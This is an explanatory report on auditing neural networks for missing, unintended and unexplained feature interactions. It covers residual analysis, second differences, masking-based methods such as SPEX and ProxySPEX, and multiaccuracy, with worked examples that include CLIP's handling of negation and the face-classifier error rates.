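# Auditing neural networks for missing and unintended interactions between features

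## Features, interactions and what counts as unintended

A neural network is a function controlled by many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by reducing the network's error on examples. Nobody specifies which properties of the input the network should use, so an auditor has to find out which ones it uses, how it combines them, and whether that combination suits the task.

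A feature is a property that the network represents and uses. An interaction is a joint effect of two or more variables that is not the sum of their separate effects. In a film review, the word "not" lowers the verdict in "not good" and raises it in "not bad", so no fixed score for "not" can fit both phrases. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) uses these word pairs as examples. It traces the study of interactions back to nineteenth-century field trials at the Rothamsted agricultural station, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert tested treatments in combination. In the 1920s, the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only experiments that combine treatments give any information about interactions.

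### A regression that leaves out a product

Statisticians routinely check for missing interactions, and the check works well when the variables have names. Suppose an outcome follows the rule 2·x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1. An analyst who does not know the rule fits the additive model y = a + b·x1 + c·x2 to equal numbers of the four possible cases. Least squares gives a = −0.75, b = 3.5 and c = 2.5.

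| x1 | x2 | True value | Fitted value | True minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.75 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5.25 | +0.75 |

The additive model accounts for 89% of the variance, but its coefficient for x1, 3.5, is wrong in every case. Switching x1 on adds 2 when x2 is off and 5 when x2 is on, and the coefficient is the average of the two.

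The last column holds the residuals. They show no pattern against x1 alone, because they average zero at both x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, and the same is true for x2. The pattern appears only when the analyst looks at both variables together, with positive residuals where x1 and x2 agree and negative residuals where they differ. NIST's *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, advises analysts to plot residuals against every available variable, including candidates left out of the model, because systematic structure in any of these plots means that the model's form can be improved. The product x1·x2 is one such candidate, and adding it gives a fit with coefficients 0, 2, 1 and 3 and residuals of zero.

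A shorter route to the same answer is the second difference:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3.

The second difference is the effect of x1 when x2 is on (5) minus its effect when x2 is off (2). It is zero for any purely additive function, so the residuals in the table contain the whole interaction, and their second difference is also 3. Epidemiologists call this an "interaction contrast", as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*. Tsang and colleagues give the general definition, for variables that take many values or for groups of three or more. A function contains an interaction among a set of variables if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one variable of the set. By this definition, sin(x1 + x2) contains an interaction even though it has no product term.

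Whether two features interact, and how strongly, depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out three scales for a trial of two treatments: differences between response rates, ratios of rates, and ratios of odds. For example, if the response rate is 10% with neither treatment, 20% with either one alone, and 40% with both, the second difference is 10 percentage points, so the treatments interact on the difference scale. They do not interact on the ratio scale, because each treatment doubles the rate and both together quadruple it. An auditor can likewise read a network's output as a raw score or as a probability, so a claim about an interaction means little unless the auditor states which one they used.

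### Why the check does not carry over to a large network

Every step above relied on a list of variables. The analyst had columns named x1 and x2 and could plot the residuals against their product. A language model's input is a string of text and its internal quantities are unlabelled numbers, so an analyst who wants to follow NIST's advice to try every available variable has no list to start from.

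Developers once supplied such a list themselves by writing code that turned raw data into chosen variables, which made their assumptions explicit. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes how automatic feature extraction replaced this work. Designers now choose the training data and an objective, the quantity that training minimises, but infinitely many functions fit a given dataset perfectly. Reading the data is not enough to determine which function training will find. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can pick up unintended biases from data that look benign and contain no explicit cue.

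An auditor also cannot label the network's units one by one, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions that stand for different features then overlap, so one unit responds to several unrelated features and one feature spreads over many units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, and that researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights, for instance with feature dictionaries (learned sets of directions).

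### The parts of a transformer

Most networks that auditors study today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how strongly one position should draw on another, and copies a transformed version of the information there. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds to the stream a fixed vector scaled by the result. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the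 vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. A layer's activation is the set of numbers it produces for one input. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise treats each MLP neuron as a unit that adds its own contribution to the residual stream. Addition alone creates no interaction, so interactions arise where a later component applies a nonlinear function to the sum. One neuron is enough for the regression example. Since max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) equals 1 when both variables are on and 0 otherwise, a network can compute the rule exactly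 as 2·x1 + x2 plus three times that neuron's output. A network can therefore usually represent the product, unlike the additive regression. But it may not have learned to do so, and neurons carry no labels from which an auditor could find out.

Ablation is the plainest way to find out what a component contributes: the auditor switches it off and measures what changes. Zero ablation replaces its output with zero. In the example the prediction for (1,1) then drops from 6 to 3 and the other three predictions stay as they were. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which here is 0.25. The prediction for (1,1) becomes 3.75 and the others rise by 0.75. Either way the second difference falls from 3 to 0, but the errors look quite different. The choice matters most for a component that adds nearly the same amount whatever the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence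 Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the case of a head that always adds 100 to the stream. Zeroing such a head could wreck the model's performance although its output carries no information about the input, and mean ablation avoids that mistake. (Activation patching, a relative of ablation, puts in the component's value from another chosen input.)

### Three faults an audit may look for

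An unintended dependency is a feature or interaction that the network uses but its designers did not want it to. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found one in how language models respond to sentence patterns. A model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence of parts of speech.

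Their controlled experiment is less striking than the nonsense question but gives better evidence. They trained OLMo-2 models further on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact came with its own sentence pattern. When the researchers replaced key words with their antonyms, which changes the meaning but keeps the pattern, accuracy stayed between 0.90 and 0.93 for the instruction-tuned models. When they put the same facts into a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell from above 0.9 to between 0.40 and 0.51. Random words in the right pattern lowered accuracy to 0.24 or less, so the pattern alone does not produce the answer. It acts jointly with the names and with wording that is still somewhat fluent.

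A missing interaction is a joint effect that the task requires but the network does not compute. For example, CLIP is an OpenAI network that scores how well a caption matches an image. A toaster in the image should raise the score of "a kitchen with a toaster" and lower the score of "a kitchen with no toaster". The task therefore requires a large negative second difference between the toaster in the image and the "no" in the caption. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, report that CLIP still scores the caption with "no" higher for images that contain a toaster. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, CLIP chose correctly 69.1% of the time when the right caption was affirmative, and 6.8% of the time when it only said that something was absent.

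The failure occurs even though "no" leaves a trace in the network. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear classifier on activations from CLIP's text encoder, and it separated captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. The classifier could do this by detecting negation words, so its accuracy doesn't show that the encoder records which object the caption denies. Still, pushing the activations along the classifier's direction raised the share of searches whose top image fitted the query from 44.9% to 54.3%. The network therefore has information about negation, but its scoring makes too little use of it. The failure is specific to this family of networks, which match images with text. Newer multimodal language models typically do well on simple yes/no questions about images, which is why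 Sammani and colleagues used them as judges.

An unexplained interaction is a joint effect that the network computes but the auditor's description leaves out. The fault is in the description, and the network may be working perfectly. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built graphs of the steps by which a language model arrives at its next token. To keep the graphs simple, they held fixed the pattern of which positions attend to which. They then gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but no further. In small transformers, where researchers have worked out the mechanism, an attention head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". The graph omits this match between two positions,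 which is the interesting part of the computation.

The word "residual" has three meanings in the study of these three faults. A prediction residual is the true answer minus the model's prediction, as in the last column of the table. A reconstruction residual is an activation minus a feature dictionary's approximation of it, and it can be large even when the network makes no errors. The residual stream is not an error. The rest of this report always uses "residual" with its qualifier.

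### Where the standard of "intended" comes from

The second difference in the regression example is 3 whether or not anyone wanted the two variables to interact. Measurement can show that a network uses a feature and how much the output depends on it. To conclude that the network should not use the feature, an auditor needs a standard from outside the network: a written specification, a causal account of the task, or a reviewer's judgement.

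A medical case shows how far these can diverge. Zech and colleagues, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), trained networks on chest X-rays from several hospital systems. As Bell and Wang recount, heat maps showed that a network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place it slightly differently, so the token betrays the hospital, and the hospital predicts the disease. It predicts it rather well. A rule that ignored the image and used only each hospital system's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861, against 0.931 for a network trained on the pooled images. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.)

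Few readers would defend the token, but they could object to it for different reasons. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations, the field's usual name for unwanted dependencies, and classified the reasons researchers gave for objecting to them. Researchers objected that the correlation would not hold on new data in 44% of the papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 36%, that it was harmful in 28%, and that a human would not use it in 18%. Papers could give several reasons. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition.

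A causal account has two weaknesses, although it looks like the most objective of the standards. First, someone has to supply the causal structure, because a fixed set of training data rarely determines it. Second, a correlation without a causal link can still be useful. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight would do fairly well. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) lists a medical example among the shortcuts of chest X-ray models, which is whether the patient was lying down for a portable scan, a position associated with severe disease. A hospital might accept that dependency in a model that ranks patients by urgency, but should not accept it in one that reads the lung tissue.

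Using performance on new data to decide what counts as unintended requires choosing a population, and the result depends on that choice. The token keeps its predictive value on new patients from the same hospitals but may lose it elsewhere. No function generalises to every possible population, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely name the populations they mean. Formal definitions also depend on a choice. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and a spurious attribute that does not predict the label, and takes the set of spurious attributes as given.

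The three faults rely to different degrees on a standard of what is intended. The auditor needs a view of what the task requires to call an interaction missing, though for "no toaster" that requirement is hardly open to dispute. An unexplained interaction can be identified without a standard of intent, because the auditor only compares the network with a description of it. Whether a dependency is unintended depends entirely on the standard. If the standard does not mention a dependency, the auditor can report that it exists and how large it is, but someone with authority over the task has to decide whether it may stay.

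## Measuring interactions between inputs

When the variables are the inputs themselves, an auditor has at least part of the list that the statistician had. The inputs are the columns of a table, the words of a text or the patches of an image, and an auditor can name and remove them. The number of combinations makes measuring their interactions difficult. A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of two to five words, and the joint effect of two words can depend on which of the other 98 are present.

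### Early methods and what limited them

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, read interactions straight from the weights. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, works on multilayer perceptrons. Paths that never meet before the output simply add up there, so inputs that interact must feed a common hidden unit. This alone doesn't narrow the search much, because most trained weights are non-zero and nearly every hidden unit receives every input. The method therefore ranks the candidates by strength. For unit i in the first hidden layer and a group of inputs I, the strength is

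ω_i(I) = z_i · μ(|W_i,I|).

Here W_i,I is the weights from the group into the unit, and z_i is the unit's influence on the output, computed by multiplying the absolute weights of all later layers. The function μ is a kind of average that must be zero when any input in the group has zero weight, because that input takes no part in the interaction. The minimum meets this requirement, unlike the ordinary mean, which stays positive. The only groups the method considers at each unit are the two inputs with the largest weights, the three with the largest weights, and so on. With p inputs, this gives p − 1 candidates per unit, compared with almost 2^p in an exhaustive search.

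The neuron from the regression example, 3·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), has two incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. Its strength is 3, the same as the second difference. If the −1 becomes +1, the neuron never switches off for on/off inputs, so it is purely additive. Its strength is still 3, though, because the formula ignores the constant. Transformers pose a bigger problem. Their first-layer weights act on vector coordinates, not words, and information from different words is combined in attention heads, where the strength of each connection depends on the text.

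Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced in 2020, build on Integrated Gradients, a way of using derivatives to divide an output among the inputs. The auditor moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input and adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along the way. For the rule 2·x1 + x2 + 3·x1·x2 at (1,1), x1 gets 3.5 and x2 gets 2.5. Applying the same procedure to each share assigns 0.75 of x1's share to x2 and 0.75 of x2's share to x1. The pair therefore receives 1.5, half of the interaction term's value of 3, and the other half stays with the single inputs.

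The procedure needs second derivatives, which are zero in a network of max(0, ·) units because the network is piecewise linear. Even the small network that computes this rule would score zero. Users have to replace these units with smooth ones first, then compute a table whose size grows with the square of the number of inputs.

Shapley–Taylor indices, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed in the same year, need no derivatives. The auditor masks some inputs, meaning that a placeholder takes their place, and records the output. Let m(S) be the joint effect of exactly the group S when everything else is masked, after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups. For a pair, m is the second difference. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give the general formula, which for pairs becomes

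index(i,j) = Σ m(S) / C(|S|,2), summed over all groups S that contain both i and j.

C(|S|,2) is the number of pairs inside S, so each of the three pairs in a three-way effect gets one third of it. In the regression example, the pair gets 3 and the single inputs get 2 and 1, which add up to the output of 6. Computing these values exactly requires the output for all 2^n subsets, which is over a million for 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for such indices at about 20 inputs.

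Archipelago (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, also 2020) reduces the number of model calls by testing each pair in only two contexts, one with all the other inputs present and one with all of them masked. It averages the squares of the two second differences, then merges pairs that share an input into larger groups. For 1,000 words, this still takes about a million model calls, and it misses any pair that interacts only when some, but not all, of the other words are present.

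For tables with few columns, *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) draws on the factorial designs of Fisher's time. It divides each column into bins and fits a model to the network's predictions. The model has an overall average, a list of single effects for each column and a table of joint effects for each pair, shifted so that each row and column sums to zero. In the regression example, the pair's table contains +0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and +0.75, which are the prediction residuals of the additive fit. The score is their root mean square, 0.75.

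On three regression problems with five to eight inputs, ORACLE ranked pairs of inputs more accurately than five Shapley-based methods in nearly all settings. The comparison favours ORACLE, since the "correct" ranking came from the same kind of decomposition that ORACLE estimates. The result also depends on the number of bins. On data about aerofoil noise, the ranking score (1 is perfect) was 0.98 with five bins per column and 0.85 with nine, because fine bins leave too few examples in each cell. Kim and colleagues found ORACLE less competitive on representations of images and text.

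The five methods return 3, 1.5, 3, 9 and 0.75 for the same rule, so a score is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same method.

### Masking and the Fourier transform

SPEX and ProxySPEX, the methods that now handle long texts, need only a model's outputs, so they also work on models whose weights are secret. The auditor chooses one text with n words. For a subset S of these words, f(S) is the model's output when the words in S stay and a placeholder replaces the rest. This output must be a single number, such as the logit of "positive" for a sentiment classifier. For a model that writes text, researchers usually measure how likely the model is to give the same answer it gave for the full text.

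The Fourier transform of f assigns a coefficient to every group of words T:

F(T) = 2^(−n) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S).

The sum adds the output f(S) if S contains an even number of the words in T and subtracts it if S contains an odd number. Summing the coefficients with the same signs recovers the outputs, f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), so the transform loses no information.

This example uses the text "not good" and a classifier with the invented scores below. The coefficient of the pair "not" and "good" is (0 − (−1) − 3 + (−2)) / 4 = −1.

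| Words kept | Score f | Coefficient F of that group | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| not | −1 | +1.5 | −2 |
| good | +3 | −0.5 | +2 |
| not, good | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The second difference is −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4, which is four times the pair's coefficient. Kang and colleagues give the general conversion as (−2)^|T|·F(T). In a longer text of n words, 4·F for a pair is its average second difference over all 2^(n−2) ways of keeping or masking the other words. For a single word the factor is −2, which gives average effects of +1 for "good" and −3 for "not".

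An additive explanation uses only the coefficients of single words and the constant. Here all its predictions are off by 1, and it accounts for 71% of the variance in the scores. Researchers call this share, R², the faithfulness of an explanation and measure it on masks they did not use for fitting.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

A 100-word text has 2^100 coefficients, so the search is hopeless unless most of them are close to zero, which they are in practice. *SPEX* reports that only a tiny fraction of coefficients were non-zero in its fitted descriptions, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large. Most of the large ones involve fewer than five words.

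SPEX exploits this by choosing its masks in advance. A random code sorts all possible groups into 256 buckets, and 256 matching masks give the sum of the coefficients in each bucket. Because large coefficients are rare, many buckets contain only one. To identify the group that a large coefficient belongs to, the algorithm repeats the batch, each time flipping a fixed set of words in every mask so that kept words are masked and masked words are kept. A flip changes the sign of F(T) if it affects an odd number of the words in T. The flips follow an error-correcting code like those used in digital communication, so the list of sign changes identifies the words in T even when smaller coefficients in the bucket corrupt a few of the signs. The algorithm then subtracts that coefficient wherever it occurs, which isolates others, and repeats the process. For 100 words and groups of up to five, it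 needs about 20,000 model calls.

That is too many for a large model. ProxySPEX saves calls by also relying on hierarchy, meaning that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the groups left after dropping one word usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-caption task. For the groups with the largest coefficients, more than 80% of these smaller groups were also among the largest. Both tasks used fairly small models (DistilBERT and CLIP), so the evidence for hierarchy in large generative models is more indirect.

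The algorithm first masks random subsets of the words and records the model's outputs. It then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. These are a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Finally, the algorithm computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest; about 200 are enough.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because a tree that splits on "not" and then on "good" contains each word's individual effect as well as their joint effect. With "not" masked, the scores 0 and 3 have half-sum 1.5 and half-difference −1.5. With "not" present, the scores −1 and −2 have half-sum −1.5 and half-difference 0.5. The same operation on the two half-sums gives 0 and 1.5, and on the two half-differences it gives −0.5 and −1. These four values are the coefficients in the table.

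Butler and colleagues tested the method on four datasets.

| Dataset | Inputs that the masks remove | Inputs per example | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | sentences | 64–128 | a small Llama model |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a paragraph) | words | 256–512 | a small Llama model |
| MS-COCO (images with captions) | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

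ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than the LASSO, a sparse additive fit, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls on the sentiment and caption tasks. Running time fell by less, about threefold and fivefold, because fitting the trees also takes time. With few calls, SPEX did no better than the additive fit, so accounting for interactions helps only if the auditor can make enough model calls to estimate them.

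High faithfulness means that the description predicts the model's outputs for masked texts. It is harder to check whether the description also matches how people would combine the evidence. In HotpotQA, people have labelled the sentences needed for each answer, and in one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three labelled sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that the annotators marked only which sentences are needed, not how they combine. The labels can therefore confirm which sentences matter, but not that the model needs them jointly.

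Trees do worse when the hierarchy is absent. Boosted trees lost their advantage in simulations with ten random groups of five inputs and no effects from smaller groups. Rare combinations also make planted triggers hard to find. If a ten-word phrase has an effect only when complete, a random mask that keeps each word with probability one half preserves the whole phrase once in 1,024 tries on average.

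A successor appeared in May 2026. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which need not be those of the network. Their method, ProxySHAP, splits the quantity in two:

interaction in f = interaction in the proxy + interaction in (f − proxy).

It computes the proxy's part exactly, with computation that no longer explodes as the trees get deeper, and estimates the other part from the same model calls. Across 54 datasets it had lower error than ProxySPEX, including on models that are not themselves trees. The correction for the proxy's errors has limited use because its noise grows quickly with the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it only for fewer than about 30 inputs, or when the number of calls far exceeds n^(k−1) for n inputs and groups of size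 k. For triples in a 500-word text, that means far more than 250,000 calls, so for long inputs the auditor still gets a description of the proxy. On CLIP the correction didn't improve the estimate and took about ten times as long.

### Attention heads and training images as inputs

The n variables can also be parts of the model. Butler and colleagues used the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the variables and the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history as the output. They masked a head by setting its own output to zero. They then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep, based on 5,000 random subsets. On the remaining 111 questions, the pruned models scored higher than those pruned with the LASSO or the best of 5,000 random choices. The heads contributed almost additively in early layers, but in the last three layers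 interactions, mostly between heads of the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation.

Heads of one layer add their outputs, so it may seem odd that they interact at all. Part of the explanation may be the measurement. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes a wrong one, so two heads that raise its logit additively can still interact on the accuracy scale. The researchers also rescaled each layer's output by the share of heads they had kept, which makes every head's contribution depend on how many neighbours remain. Since they rescaled all layers, this doesn't explain why the interactions grow with depth. (Patching gives another way to measure interactions between components, which belongs with the search for errors inside the network.)

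In the other case study, the variables were the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and f(S) was the margin by which a network trained only on the images in S classified a test image correctly. The researchers reused 300,000 existing training runs. Some groups of images were redundant, such as dogs with similar outlines that jointly affected the classification of a horse. Others were synergistic and together set a boundary between classes that no single image could set. This evidence is weaker than that from the pruning experiment because it consists of examples that readers must judge by eye. One supposedly synergistic group also contained near-duplicate images of birds.

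### Interactions that networks represent weakly

Two inputs may interact in one context and not in another. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, sorted interactions by the size of the context. By the "order" m of an interaction they mean the number of other inputs present, not the number of inputs that interact. For a pair i, j they average the second difference over all contexts S with m members:

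I^(m)(i,j) = average of f(S+i+j) − f(S+i) − f(S+j) + f(S).

They computed this for image classifiers, networks for 3D shapes, BERT-type language models and networks for tabular data. The typical magnitude was high when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the inputs were present, and much lower in between. This U-shape appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and persisted.

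The researchers explain this through the training signal. There are C(n−2, m) contexts of size m, a number that peaks at middle values of m. If different contexts change the weights in unrelated directions, the changes largely cancel, and the signal shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts. For 20 inputs, the formula gives a signal at m = 9 that is about 0.2% of its value at m = 0. Real networks fit a gentler curve, which the researchers obtained by setting the number of inputs in the formula much lower than the networks' actual number.

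The low values in the middle of the U-shape can reflect inconsistent interactions as well as weak ones. The measure averages over contexts before it takes the magnitude, so a pair scores near zero if its joint effect is strongly positive in some half-filled contexts and strongly negative in others.

Either way, an auditor can use the finding to decide where to look for missing interactions. Suppose two symptoms jointly indicate a disease only if some, but not all, of the other clinical findings are present. A network is less likely to learn a dependency like this than one that holds in every context. The cause would be the training rather than the network's capacity, since Deng and colleagues strengthened interactions of a chosen order by adding a term to the training objective.

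ProxySPEX coefficients are computed from random masks. In a review of 256 words, about 95% of these masks keep between 112 and 144 words, so a coefficient almost exclusively describes contexts that keep about half the words, where pair interactions are weakest. Two words can have a coefficient near zero and still interact strongly in the full review, which is what users submit. Shapley interactions weight all context sizes equally, so this problem affects them less.

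### Using the scores in both directions

An auditor who expects a particular interaction can test for it directly, without a search. Four model calls give the second difference in the full text, and a few hundred more show how it varies when other words are removed. Suppose a second classifier also scores 0 for the empty text, −1 for "not" and +3 for "good", but +2 for "not good". Its second difference is zero, so the interaction is missing. The classifier subtracts a little for "not" wherever it occurs, so it still scores the phrase as positive. An auditor could test CLIP's treatment of "no toaster" in the same way.

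A zero can have causes other than a fault in the network. The words may have been so far down the list that ProxySPEX dropped their coefficient, in which case the four direct calls can determine whether the interaction is really zero. Averaging over texts can also produce a zero. If the first classifier scores "bad" at −3 and "not bad" at 0, the second difference is +4, which cancels the −4 of "not good", although the classifier handles both phrases correctly. Averaging the magnitudes avoids this.

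Searching can find interactions that nobody expected. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an altered version of the trolley problem, the dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP, an additive method, attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", a combination typical of the original problem.

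The two explanations predict different results, and Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little, whereas replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence than the score, because the altered texts are ordinary English without placeholders. The evidence still comes from one prompt, and changing four words disturbs a text more than changing two, so a full test would also replace other sets of four words.

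The second difference is symmetric, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether "not" modifies "good" or the other way round. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) proposes a directional score that measures how much one word influences the importance an additive method assigns to another.

### Where the scores mislead

Every score based on masking depends on the network's output for inputs with missing parts, which may be unlike anything in its training data. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes the options for images. Grey or black patches add information, since the network may react to them as objects, while blurring leaves coarse shapes visible. For text, the paper recommends a mask token, which it considers free of such artefacts. This is more plausible for BERT-type models, which are trained with mask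 tokens, than for models trained only to continue ordinary text. The choice of masking method may not matter much, however. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, switching between deleting words, blocking attention to them and substituting other tokens changed the rate of correctly recognised interactions by at most 0.05. But all three methods produce unnatural text, so their agreement can't rule out a shared error.

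Except for ORACLE's tables and the weight-based scores, the results also apply to only one input at a time. The trolley finding concerns one paragraph, and "trolley" and "lever" might not interact in other texts. To make a general claim about the network, an auditor has to repeat the analysis over many texts, but words in different texts do not line up like the columns of a table. Each text also takes thousands of calls to the network, so analyzing many of them requires a lot of compute.

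Second differences can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 are binary and always equal in the training data. Then the rules x1, (x1 + x2)/2 and x1·x2 fit the data equally well, but their second differences are 0, 0 and 1. These values differ only because the rules give different outputs for (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur in the training data. A large second difference may therefore describe behaviour that no user will ever see.

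Averaging over real data instead of masking avoids the impossible cases but creates a different error. ORACLE defines its target interaction as the average output given both inputs, minus the overall average and each input's own effect. Suppose f is x1 + x2, and the two inputs are always equal, with both on (1) half the time and off (0) otherwise. The overall average is 1. When x1 is on, x2 is on too, so the average output is 2 and x1 appears to have an effect of 1, as does x2. When both are on, the formula gives an interaction of 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, even though f only adds its inputs.

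## Searching a model's errors for a missing interaction

The scores in the last section measure interactions that a network computes. A missing interaction scores zero, like most other pairs of inputs, so the score gives no hint to an auditor who did not already suspect it. The network's errors can give that hint if the auditor has true answers to compare with its outputs. As in the regression example, the auditor computes the prediction residuals and asks whether anything predicts them. (Reconstruction residuals are a separate matter.)

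### Testing the residuals against many functions at once

A residual plot compares the errors with one variable at a time. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use a condition that covers a whole class C of test functions. A model f is multiaccurate if

|E[c(x)·(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

Here y is the true answer, E is the average over the population, α is a tolerance, and c gives each input a number between −1 and 1. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the expression equals the group's share of the population times the model's average error in that group, where errors in opposite directions cancel.

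An auditor can check a short list of functions one by one. For a larger class, the auditor trains a simple model h, such as a linear regression or a shallow decision tree, to predict the residuals. Its inputs can be named attributes or the network's own activations. The auditor needs examples the network has not trained on, because networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and leave few errors to study, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out. The auditor then averages h(x)·(f(x) − y) over fresh examples. If the result exceeds α, the auditor looks for what the examples with the largest positive or negative h(x) have in common. Kim and colleagues also use h to correct the predictions and then repeat the audit, so the next round can find what the first one missed.

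### A failure in one combination of two words

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 one-line film reviews as positive (1) or negative (0). A residual is +1 when the classifier calls a positive review negative, and −1 when it calls a negative review positive. The numbers below are invented.

| "not" | "good" | Reviews | Errors | Accuracy | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4,100 | 300 | 92.7% | −60 |
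| yes | no | 2,900 | 120 | 95.9% | +60 |
| no | yes | 2,900 | 120 | 95.9% | +60 |
| yes | yes | 100 | 60 | 40.0% | −60 |

Accuracy is 94% overall, and also 94% for reviews with "not", without "not", with "good" and without "good". The residuals sum to zero in each of these four groups, so a linear regression of the residuals on the two words gives coefficients of exactly zero. The problem shows up only when the auditor adds the product of the two words to the regression, where its coefficient is about −0.66. This coefficient is the second difference of the average residuals, so the joint effect of the two words on the classifier's answers falls short of their joint effect on the true labels by that amount.

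A decision tree may miss the failure too. Tree algorithms usually choose one split at a time, and splitting on "not" or "good" alone doesn't separate high error rates from low ones, so nothing favors either word over the hundreds of other columns for the first split. The auditor has to add products of features to the test class explicitly.

The tolerance also matters, because a model that gets 60% of these reviews wrong would pass at α = 0.01. The multiaccuracy expression for the product is only 60/10,000 = 0.006. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes the same problem with a related measure, and also reports each group's error relative to the group's size.

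The exact cancellation in the table is artificial. In a real case from Kim and colleagues, the error rates for single attributes revealed a problem but understated it. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female, then tested it on 415 photographs balanced by gender and skin tone. The error rate was 21.6% for women and 18.8% for people with darker skin. When the results were split by both attributes, it was 39.8% for women with darker skin, 5.2% for women with lighter skin, 1.0% for men with darker skin and zero for men with lighter skin. The second difference across these four groups is 33.6 percentage points.

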